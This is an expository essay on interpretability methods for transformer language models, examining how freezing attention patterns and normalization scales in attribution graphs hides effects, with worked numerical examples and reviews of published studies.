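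This happens in the version of the running example where the second position has a value of 1. When x is removed, the response of the attention weights contributes +0.381, more than a quarter of the size of the true effect. The full gradient estimates that contribution as −0.210, which has the wrong sign, so freezing is more accurate even though it omits the contribution entirely.

The GPT-2 Large figures can be read the same way. RelP and attribution patching differ only in how they treat normalization and activation functions, yet RelP's estimates correlate with the truth at 0.956 and attribution patching's at 0.006. If the gradient's version of the term RelP omits had been small, the two sets of estimates would have been nearly the same, so it must have been large and mostly wrong. This supports Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' explanation that gradients in deep networks are noisy.

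The correlation of 0.956 is also evidence about the true response, because a large response that varied independently of the frozen estimates would have lowered it. So across the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the true response is either small or roughly proportional to the frozen estimate. The correlation doesn't distinguish these cases, since it would be just as high if every frozen estimate were double the true effect. It could also stay high if the estimates for a few components with modest effects were badly wrong, because the largest effects influence it most.

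These results do not extend to attention patterns, which RelP did not freeze. The best evidence on freezing patterns comes from You and colleagues, who found that it predicts the effect of removing words moderately well in short sentences and poorly in long reviews. Kramár and colleagues found queries and keys whose effects the gradient missed, which shows that a pattern can respond strongly to a change even when the gradient through it is close to zero. In those cases, the frozen and full gradients give similar but wrong estimates.

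## The case against: when the attention pattern is the explanation

The main objection to freezing attention patterns is that in many behaviours the important step is determining where to attend. In a multiple-choice question, for example, all the answer letters are already in the prompt, and the model only has to attend to the right one and copy it. A graph with frozen attention patterns shows the letter being copied but doesn't explain why the model attended to that letter.

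Freezing attention can hide a large effect even in a single head. Suppose a head attends over eleven positions. One has a value of 1 and an attention score of k = 4, and the other ten have values and scores of 0. Softmax gives the first position a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10) = 0.845, so the output is 0.845. Setting k to 0 would make every weight 1/11 and reduce the output to 0.091, a drop of about 89%. A frozen explanation treats the 0.845 weight as a constant that multiplies the value, so it attributes the whole output to whatever wrote the value and none of it to whatever produced the score.

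The frozen explanation is still right about the value, since setting the value to zero would bring the output to zero. But it attributes nothing to k, however large k is. The full gradient does better here, estimating the effect of removing k as 0.523 when the true effect is 0.754, but it fails when attention is stronger. At k = 12, removing the score would lower the output by 0.909, but the gradient estimate is only 0.0007 because the softmax has saturated.

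### Two prompts the graphs don't explain

Ameisen and colleagues published examples of this failure along with their method. One is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote it. This shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but it doesn't explain why the model copied "Sally" rather than other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "loved".

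The likely reason is induction, since the current token is "Aunt" and the earlier "Sally" also follows "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had worked out this mechanism in two-layer models four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backward on this prompt.

Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens following "(b)" and to a direct path from the token "B" itself, but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Outside the graph, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter a great deal. They guessed that the last position attends to whichever option carries the "correct answer" features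 and copies its letter, but they couldn't check this with the graph.

They write that the missing attention circuits make the graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these. They suspect that attention is the crux on a wide variety of prompts, but they don't measure how often.

### Expanding the attention score

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) published a fix in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It relies on attention scores being bilinear before the softmax, which means that a score is linear in the stream at the query position if the key side is fixed, and likewise for the key position if the query side is fixed.

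They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which lets them write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here x_q and x_k are the streams at the query and key positions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Feature i is active at the query position with strength a_i and direction v_i, and feature j is defined the same way at the key position. Each term in the sum is a QK attribution, which measures how much a query feature and a key feature together raise or lower the score. The terms add up to the score exactly.

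Kamath and colleagues looked at a version of the induction prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", where the model has just read "Aunt Mary" for the second time. Two kinds of pair stood out. Features for "Mary" on the query side matched features for "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. The cross terms were weak. With invented numbers that add up to the score of 4 in the eleven-position head, the pattern looks like this:

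| Query side | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Suppose the other ten scores stay at zero. Deleting the query-side "Mary" feature lowers the score by 2.6, and the attention weight falls from 0.845 to 0.289. Deleting the key-side "token after 'Mary'" feature lowers the score by 2.4, and the weight falls to 0.331. Deleting both lowers the score by only 2.5, because the large term depends on both features and disappears when either is deleted. The credit therefore belongs to the pair, and any way of dividing it between the two features is a convention, as it is for the interaction between a value and its weight.

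The number of terms is a practical problem. If a hundred features are active at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and read the largest ones.

The expansion also keeps one quantity frozen. The terms add up only if the normalization scale stays at its recorded value.

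### Finding the heads behind an edge

Knowing why a head attended somewhere is useful only if that head contributed to the behaviour. An edge in a transcoder graph doesn't identify the heads involved, because it adds up the contributions of every route between two features. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. With 12 heads per layer, a route can pass through any one of them or bypass them all through the residual stream, so two layers give 169 routes and ten layers give 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion.

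Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting features at every layer into the graph. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so a signal can pass through one head at most before it reaches another node. The part of the edge that goes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · A_h(p_t, p_s)

where s is the source feature, t is the target, V_h and O_h are head h's value and output matrices, and A_h(p_t, p_s) is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The term for each head is called its head loading. To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings and then reads the QK attributions for those heads.

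This solution replaces transcoders with features on the residual stream, which leaves the real MLP between one set of nodes and the next, so attributions through it are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that these attributions may be hard to interpret, or may hold only very close to the prompt in question. They accepted this because in their two alternatives, which placed features on the attention layers instead, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

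The head loadings also treat the recorded attention weights as constants, so the method adds an explanation of the attention scores to a graph whose edges still depend on frozen attention patterns.

### Interventions on queries and keys

Kamath and colleagues tested these explanations by modifying features on the query or key side of selected heads and letting the attention patterns change in response, as any test of queries and keys must.

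On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general, and especially to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from their keys at "Sally". The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to alter that many heads because others seemed to compensate. With the remaining attention patterns frozen, fewer than half as many were enough.

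They also traced how the token "Sally" gets the information that it follows "Aunt". Another group of heads attends from first names back to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", matching query-side "first name" features with key-side features for a title that precedes a name. This agrees with the standard two-step account of induction, except that the matching uses the meanings of the words as well as their identity. They left the role of word order for later work, so their account doesn't explain which name the model would choose if the text mentioned two aunts.

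The next prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't show what turned one into the other. The head loadings traced these edges to a limited set of heads. When the researchers suppressed "opposite" features on the query side of these heads, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" and similar words, such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

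For the World War II question, the QK attributions supported the earlier guess. The heads that fetch the answer always tend to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened these features at option B, and in some runs also strengthened them at A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

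But this doesn't explain how the "correct answer" features became active on 1945. The graph suggests that they combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace the connection further because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. Explaining the attention pattern was necessary here, but not enough to explain how the model got the date right.

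### Concordance and discordance heads

The most surprising result came from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", and if the question says "red" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

The answer traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things in the "yellow" graph, and to a feature for discordant statements in the "red" graph. Both features get strong inputs from the word "banana", mostly from generic noun features. These inputs differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains why one prompt leads to "Yes" and the other to "No".

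Different heads carry the signal in each case. What the researchers call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The QK attributions show that the pair of "banana" and "yellow" features raises the scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, while the pair of "banana" and "red" does the opposite. The OV circuits of the two sets then turn much the same "banana" information into different answers. A graph that adds up all the heads in an edge hides this difference, which is a separate problem from explaining why the heads attended.

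In a test of this on the "yellow" prompt, one "red" feature was strengthened and one "yellow" feature weakened, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of just one of these heads could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger intervention than the reverse, which may mean that the model accepts a statement only if several checks succeed but rejects it if any one fails.

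The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model judges whether 18 + 5 = 23, features at "23" for numbers that go up in fives interact with features for "5". This raises the scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses both effects. Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum.

These experiments show that attention patterns can determine a model's answer, because the interventions changed the answer by changing where heads attended. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because they cover only a handful of prompts in one model from 2024, and the researchers chose those prompts partly because the original graphs had failed on them.

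### What a decomposed score leaves out

QK attributions explain attention scores, but a head uses attention weights, and the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. A large contribution to a score can therefore have no effect on attention. Suppose a query-side feature adds 5 to the score of all eleven positions in the example head. The first position now has a score of 9 and the others have 5. The weights don't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Yet the feature is the largest contribution to the first position's score, at 5 out of 9.

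A position's weight can also change when its own score does not. Starting from the original scores, raising the score of one of the ten competing positions from 0 to 4 lowers the weight on the first position from 0.845 to 0.462. Decomposing the first position's score would not reveal the cause, which is in the decomposition of the competing position's score.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method computes attributions, including negative ones, at every position, which provides information about competitors. But they have no automatic way to pick out the competitors that matter, so someone has to look through them by hand.

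### Attributing the attention weight itself

Franco and Crovella dealt with the competition by replacing the softmax with something linear. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define the relative attention of a position as its score minus the average score of all the others:

c_s = score_s − (1 / (d − 1)) · Σ_{j ≠ s} score_j

where d is the number of positions the head can attend to. If a position gets more than an even share of attention, its relative attention is always positive. Adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, as it should. Because the formula is linear, it splits exactly among the components that wrote to the stream.

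Relative attention treats all competitors alike, whereas the strongest competitor dominates softmax. In the example head, when a competitor's score rises to 4, relative attention falls from 4 to 3.6, a drop of 10%, while the true weight falls by 45%.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, went back to the real softmax. Their method, ACC++, asks what would have to be missing for a head not to attend to a particular position. It divides each component's contribution to the stream into separate directions, taken from the singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix. The contribution of one component in one direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ scores the candidates by integrated gradients, raising all the attention scores together from zero to their actual values:

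IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) · (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)) dt

C_ij is signal i's contribution to the score of position j, and p_j(t) is the attention weight on position j when all scores are at a fraction t of their full size. The bracketed expression is the signal's contribution to the chosen position minus its weighted average contribution to all positions, so a signal that raises every score equally gets zero. In the example where one feature adds 5 to every score, the signal behind the remaining 4 gets the full difference between the actual weight and an even share, 0.845 − 0.091 = 0.754.

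ACC++ then deletes the highest-scoring signals one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. It repeats the procedure for each earlier head it reaches. On indirect object identification, switching from relative attention to ACC++ reduced the average circuit from 205 components to 85 in GPT-2 small, and from 688 to 87 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. ACC++ also defines candidates more precisely, so the softmax doesn't account for the whole reduction.

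The resulting circuits show that one head can attend to the right word for different reasons. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Movers, has to find the name that isn't repeated. When that name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal for the second item in a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". When the name comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the Name Mover relies on broader signals about parallel structure. An explanation with frozen patterns would show the head copying a name in both cases but miss this difference. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma 2 passed the researchers' test for having a meaningful description.

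ACC++ still holds several things fixed. It keeps the keys at their recorded values when it tests signals on the query side, and keeps the queries at theirs when it tests the key side. It also takes each MLP's output as given, without tracing what caused it. Its edges represent only the causes of attention, which a frozen attribution graph leaves out, so a component that supplies what a head copies gets no edge for that.

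### Credit through queries, keys and values

Chen and colleagues' recursive method covers both parts. Starting from an output, it divides each attention head's credit among the positions the head attended to, then passes the credit back to earlier components through separate key, query and value branches. It continues until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

They compared this with a version that sends credit through keys alone, using 100 indirect object identification prompts in GPT-2 small. With all three branches, the correct name got more credit than the first mention of the repeated name on 99% of prompts. With keys only, it did so on between 55% and 78%, depending on other settings. They didn't test a values-only version, which corresponds to frozen attention, so the comparison doesn't measure what freezing would have missed.

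In a more relevant test, Chen and colleagues started the recursion from heads inside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, and checked whether the known connections appeared among the top 100 contributors. The test recovered two links that freezing attention patterns would have removed. The link from S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries appeared every time, usually ranked first among attention heads on the query branch, and the link into the keys of induction heads appeared in 98% of cases.

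The amounts of credit mean less than the rankings. Chen and colleagues give each of the three branches a third of the credit, a split they chose rather than derived from the model. On the query branch, they divide credit in proportion to each component's contribution to the raw score. A component that adds 5 to every score in the example head would therefore get five ninths of the branch's credit, even though it has no effect on the attention weights. The recursion uses the recorded attention weights, normalization scales and MLP activations throughout. Chen and colleagues describe the result as an account of what the model computed on one input, not of what it would compute if something changed.

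### Replacing or retraining the attention layer

All of these methods explain the heads a model already has. Those heads may be the wrong units, for the same reason that neurons are. A behaviour may be spread over several heads, and one head may take part in several behaviours, which researchers call attention superposition. Reading the QK circuit of a single head would then give a partial or misleading explanation.

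In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence that this happens in an 18-layer model. They trained features that could each draw on a combination of heads, and compared them with features tied to one head. Two to four times as many single-head features usually had to be active at once to reach the same accuracy, and these features more often linked words that seemed unrelated. But both kinds of feature take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't explain how the patterns form.

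The same team also tried fully replacing a real attention layer with a layer of many simple heads trained to reproduce its output. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the team couldn't overcome the training difficulties.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got such a replacement, called Lorsa, to work in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa does for attention layers what transcoders do for MLPs. In Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active on any token. Each new head reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction. The heads share query and key weights in groups of 128, so each group has one attention pattern. Lorsa computes this pattern with its own softmax instead of reusing the original heads' patterns.

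One of these heads, in a smaller model, performs induction only for the word "you". Its attention comes mainly from matching the current token with the token before an earlier "you". In the original model, two heads in the same layer share this behaviour almost equally. Other Lorsa heads take part in arithmetic. For 36 + 62, three heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three.

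As of 2026, researchers can combine Lorsa heads with transcoders in one graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B under the name "complete replacement models". Each Lorsa head appears as a node, so a reader can see which head carried a signal.

But a Lorsa head still contains a softmax, so any graph that is linear through the head has to hold its attention pattern constant. Explaining the pattern still requires a separate decomposition of the attention scores. He and colleagues also train the Lorsa layer to reproduce only the original layer's output, so its attention patterns may differ from the original ones, and a Lorsa head may attend to a word for a different reason than the original model did. Transcoders have the same weakness, and a complete replacement model has it in both its attention and MLP layers. *Dimensional Collapse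 in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) also notes that a substantial share of Lorsa's parameters end up unused, and reduces this share with a better starting point for training.

Another approach changes the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every connection between two positions an on-off switch and fine-tuned the model to keep as few switches on as possible without predicting text noticeably worse. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, with only slightly higher loss on ordinary text.

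Far fewer heads then contribute to each edge of an attribution graph. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", while the original model needed more than forty. With only five heads to examine, the researchers could work out what drove the heads' queries and keys. The keys depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", much as Kamath and colleagues had found for antonyms in a far larger model.

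These graphs still freeze every nonlinearity, and the switches add another. A connection that is off gets zero credit, even if a small change to the prompt would turn it on. The circuits also come from the fine-tuned model, which may do the task differently from the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation. The circuits can show why a deployed model gave a certain answer only if the fine-tuned model is the one deployed.

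### One hard problem or two easier ones

Defenders of freezing can accept all of these examples. Ameisen and colleagues present frozen attention as half of a two-step method and suggest studying QK circuits, as Elhage and colleagues did, for the other half. Each half gives a sum that a person can read and check. The full computation, in which values and patterns change together, can't be written as such a sum.

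The softmax that joins the two halves is also less of an obstacle than it may seem, because it can be recomputed. Suppose one feature in the eleven-position head supplies both the value of 1 and the score of 4, and a researcher halves it. Freezing alone predicts an output of 0.423. But decomposing the score shows that it will fall to 2, for which the softmax gives a new weight of 0.425. Multiplying this weight by the new value of 0.5 gives the correct output, 0.212. Kramár and colleagues' correction for queries and keys also recomputes the softmax.

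For one head, then, the two steps together lose nothing. In a deep model, the changed output alters the scores of later heads, so the researcher has to recompute those patterns too, and continuing this way eventually amounts to running the model.

The reply also assumes that researchers can study where a head attends separately from what it copies. Jermyn and colleagues found some evidence against this. When they trained features on both what moves between positions and how it moves, the features were generally easier to interpret than ones that ignored the movement. They concluded that the two are probably coupled and that researchers should study them together.

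The two-step argument defends frozen graphs only when someone takes the second step, and in practice many researchers take only the first. Hanna and Ameisen froze attention patterns in their 2026 graphs and had to investigate separately what directs attention. A September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, still describes attention routing as outside what these graphs explain. On the banana prompts, a researcher who stopped after the first step would find generic noun features leading to "Yes" in one graph and to "No" in the other, with nothing to explain the difference.

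## Normalization scales and the size of predicted effects

Freezing an attention pattern can hide why a model gave an answer. Freezing a normalization scale also hides an effect, because removing any component changes the scale and therefore how strongly everything else affects the next layer. Freezing the scale looks safer because it is only one number for each layer and position, and interpretability researchers often treat it as a technicality.

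### The part that freezing omits

In its simplest form, normalization divides a vector x by its length r:

y_i = x_i / r, where r = √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

RMSNorm differs from this only by a constant factor. Changing the entry x_j changes y_j directly, and it also changes the length, which rescales every entry of the output. The length changes at the rate x_j / r, so the derivative is

∂y_i/∂x_j = δ_ij / r − x_i x_j / r³

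where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Freezing r keeps δ_ij / r and drops the rest. For a small change v to the whole vector, the output changes by

frozen: v / r

true: (v − (x̂·v) x̂) / r

where x̂ is x divided by its length. The omitted term, (x̂·v) x̂, is the component of v that lies along x. Real normalization removes that component, while frozen normalization lets it through. If v is at right angles to x, there is nothing to remove and the two agree.

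For larger changes, take the vector (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the first entry of the output is 0.6.

| Change to (3, 4) | True first entry | With the scale frozen | Full-gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Double the 3 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Delete the 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Halve both entries | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Normalizing the vector (3, 4) divides it by its length, 5, and gives (0.6, 0.8). If the 3 is doubled while the scale stays frozen at 5, the predicted first entry is 1.2, which is impossible because no entry of a vector of length 1 can exceed 1. Freezing also predicts that deleting the 4 leaves the first entry unchanged, but that entry actually rises from 0.6 to 1. Of the three changes considered here, freezing predicts the first entry exactly only when the 3 is deleted, which is where the full gradient is least accurate.

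### Why researchers freeze it anyway

Freezing the normalization scale gives a vector that points in the right direction but has the wrong length. For example, suppose normalization divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5. If the 4 is then set to zero, the frozen scale gives (0.6, 0), while recomputing the scale gives (1, 0). In the final layer, if we ignore constant biases, the wrong scale multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. This can make the model too confident or not confident enough, but it can't change which token has the highest logit.

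*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the direction of the residual stream as far more important than its length in models that normalize each layer's input. This only partly supports freezing normalization scales, since length matters little in a real model because each layer recomputes its scale, which a frozen model does not do.

The error is also small when the removed component is small. Nanda points out that two vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal unless something correlates them, so the output of one head should have little effect on the scale. Removing a component 5% as long as the residual stream shortens the stream by about 0.1% if the component is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, and by 5% if it points in the same direction. The argument is therefore weakest for components aligned with the rest of the stream, and it doesn't cover experiments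 that change many components at once.

The strongest reason for freezing concerns how to divide up an output. With the full gradient, the credit for the first entry of (3, 4) is 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 for the 3 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384 for the 4. These add up to zero, although the entry to be explained is 0.6. Ali and colleagues proved that this happens in every LayerNorm. The fraction of the total credit that survives is

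ε / (ε + Var[x])

where Var[x] is the variance of the entries and ε is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the credit gets through. Freezing the scale gives 0.6 to the 3 and nothing to the 4, which adds up correctly.

Ali and colleagues also tested the two kinds of freezing separately on classifiers. In one test they started from a blank input and restored words from the most relevant down, recording how quickly the model became confident in the right answer. In the other they removed words from the least relevant up and recorded how much the output changed. On SST-2, a set of short movie reviews, they found:

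| Frozen in the backward pass | Restoring words (higher is better) | Removing words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention patterns | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Normalization scales | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 |

Freezing normalization alone beat freezing attention alone in both tests on all nine datasets. The later methods GIM and RelP also freeze normalization but not attention patterns. But both tests use only how a method ranks the inputs, so the results are not evidence that the scores are the right size.

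### Normalization as self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the scale's effect when an attention head stops working normally. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original scale. If the direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has offset the other 0.3.

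They expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of this repair. But when they held the outputs of all later components fixed and let only the normalization scale respond, they still recovered a significant part of the lost logit. For a head that affects only the final stream, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the scales before and after the replacement and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. A frozen explanation assumes that S/S′ is 1. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head that strongly predicts the right token tends to point the same way as other components that predict it too. Replacing its output therefore shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more.

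For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was measured on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when it was replaced with its average output, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Even a ratio of 1.02 matters, because it widens a gap of 10 between two logits by 0.2, and a head's direct effect is often notable once it exceeds 1.

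Across many layers and several models, the final normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. For each head, they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each share to between 0% and 100%, because tokens with tiny direct effects otherwise produced extreme values that dominated the average. They note that a figure of 30% could even arise if the repair exceeded the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. Elsewhere, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

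Normalization can also reverse the sign of an effect. In Pythia-160M, the last attention layer and the last MLP read the same residual stream in parallel, so when a head in that layer is ablated, only the final normalization can compensate. For one such head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it.

Some of this repair may be an artefact of the experiment. No real text makes a head output exactly zero, and a model's response to that may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either avoiding zeros or freezing normalization during these experiments. A frozen scale suits someone who wants to measure the head's direct effect, but not someone who plans to switch the head off.

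### How later layers drown out earlier ones

The normalization scale also weakens earlier vectors during an ordinary run, without any intervention. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost fivefold in total. A vector written at layer 5 and unaltered since is therefore only about a fifth as strong after normalization at layer 41.

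Their favoured explanation is that it is easier for a model to outweigh old information than to erase it. To erase a vector v, a later layer would have to write −v. But the layer reads the stream only after normalization, so v's original length can't be determined from its input. Writing new information as a slightly longer vector avoids this problem. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes the related argument that if L layers have each added an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L, so the next layer needs to write a vector about that long to overwrite it.

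Some evidence suggests that the model has learned this. In GPT-2 XL, the OV matrices of the attention heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so the growth seems to be built into the weights. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, though, the residual stream gets shorter in places.

Suppose an early layer wrote the 3 in the vector (3, 4) and a later layer wrote the 4. The later layer reduced the reading of the early information from 1.0 to 0.6, even though the 3 itself didn't change. A frozen attribution graph gives the early information the correct strength, 0.6, because it uses the recorded scale. But it has no edge for the later layer's effect on that reading, so it predicts that removing the later layer's output would leave the reading unchanged.

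Late layers can lose influence in the same way if their outputs don't grow along with the stream. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that as the stream grows, any single layer's share of it shrinks. *DepthBench* (2026) describes the contributions of deeper layers as progressively weaker, and in the controlled experiments of *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), deeper models made worse use of their layers. Whether early or late information is buried, the layers compete through the normalization scale, and an explanation that freezes the scale shows only the result of that competition.

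### Models without normalization

Nanda's argument for freezing the scale depends on models not using normalization to compute anything important, which Nanda considered an open question. Removing normalization is one way to test this.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each normalization scale in GPT-2 small with a fixed average. Replacing the scales in every layer at once damaged the model beyond recovery. Replacing them gradually worked, with continued training on a small fraction of the amount of text used in the original training. The final model's loss, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 2.900 on a large text collection called the Pile. A model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization scored 2.850. Heimersheim estimated that the difference was equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters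 to 93 million. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, accuracy was 29.5% instead of 30.0%.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to the whole GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered version of the Pile, removing normalization raised the loss by between 0.03 and 0.10 compared with the better of the original model and a control with the same extra training. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model without normalization had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01.

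The experiment shows that a model can learn to manage without normalization, which doesn't fully support Heimersheim's conclusion that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The original model may still rely on normalization, and the collapse when every scale became constant at once suggests that it does. However, that intervention is much harsher than the freezing interpretability researchers do, because it uses the same average for every text instead of the scale from the prompt under study. Baroni and colleagues wrote that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", but the evidence better supports the abstract on the website of FAR.AI, a research organization, which concludes only that normalization isn't essential for comparable performance.

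GPT-2 does use normalization to make its predictions less certain. Its last MLP contains confidence neurons, which write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they hardly affect the logits directly. But they increase the norm of the residual stream, which causes the final normalization to shrink all the logits. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after they removed normalization. Replacing any of these neurons' outputs with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization. That model was also more confident overall, with the average entropy of its predictions (a measure of uncertainty) down from 2.86 to 2.53.

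An explanation that freezes the normalization scale would attribute almost no effect to these neurons, although they control the model's confidence through that scale. In their LessWrong summary, the researchers report that removing such neurons matters much less in the largest GPT-2 models.

The final normalization seems to differ from the others. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) trained small models on simple stories while gradually replacing normalization with fixed scaling. Replacing every normalization layer except the final one raised the loss by only about 0.7–1.5%. When they replaced the final one as well, the logits grew rapidly unless they added a penalty to control the length of the residual stream. Once the correct token has the highest logit, a model can reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits,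 and without the final normalization it can do this by lengthening the residual stream. Freezing the final scale therefore affects what an explanation implies about the model's confidence more than what it implies about the choice of token.

### What removal did to the interpretability methods

Baroni and colleagues used models without normalization to measure how much error the frozen scale causes. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component adds to a logit by applying the recorded final scale to that component's output. They compared this estimate with the true effect, which they found by subtracting the component from the final stream and recomputing the scale. Across all the attention heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The error was necessarily zero in the model without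 normalization, because nothing nonlinear remains between the final stream and the logits.

The 49% isn't a typical error for one head. Suppose a head contributes d to a logit ℓ by the frozen calculation. The error is then

(S/S′ − 1) · (ℓ − d)

which depends on everything in the logit except the head's own contribution. A head that contributes nothing can still have an error if removing it changes the scale. The error also depends on where the logits have their zero point, which is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit first for this reason. Comparing two tokens avoids the problem. If the gap between two names is 3.5 after a head's contribution is taken out, a ratio of 1.02 causes an error of only 0.07.

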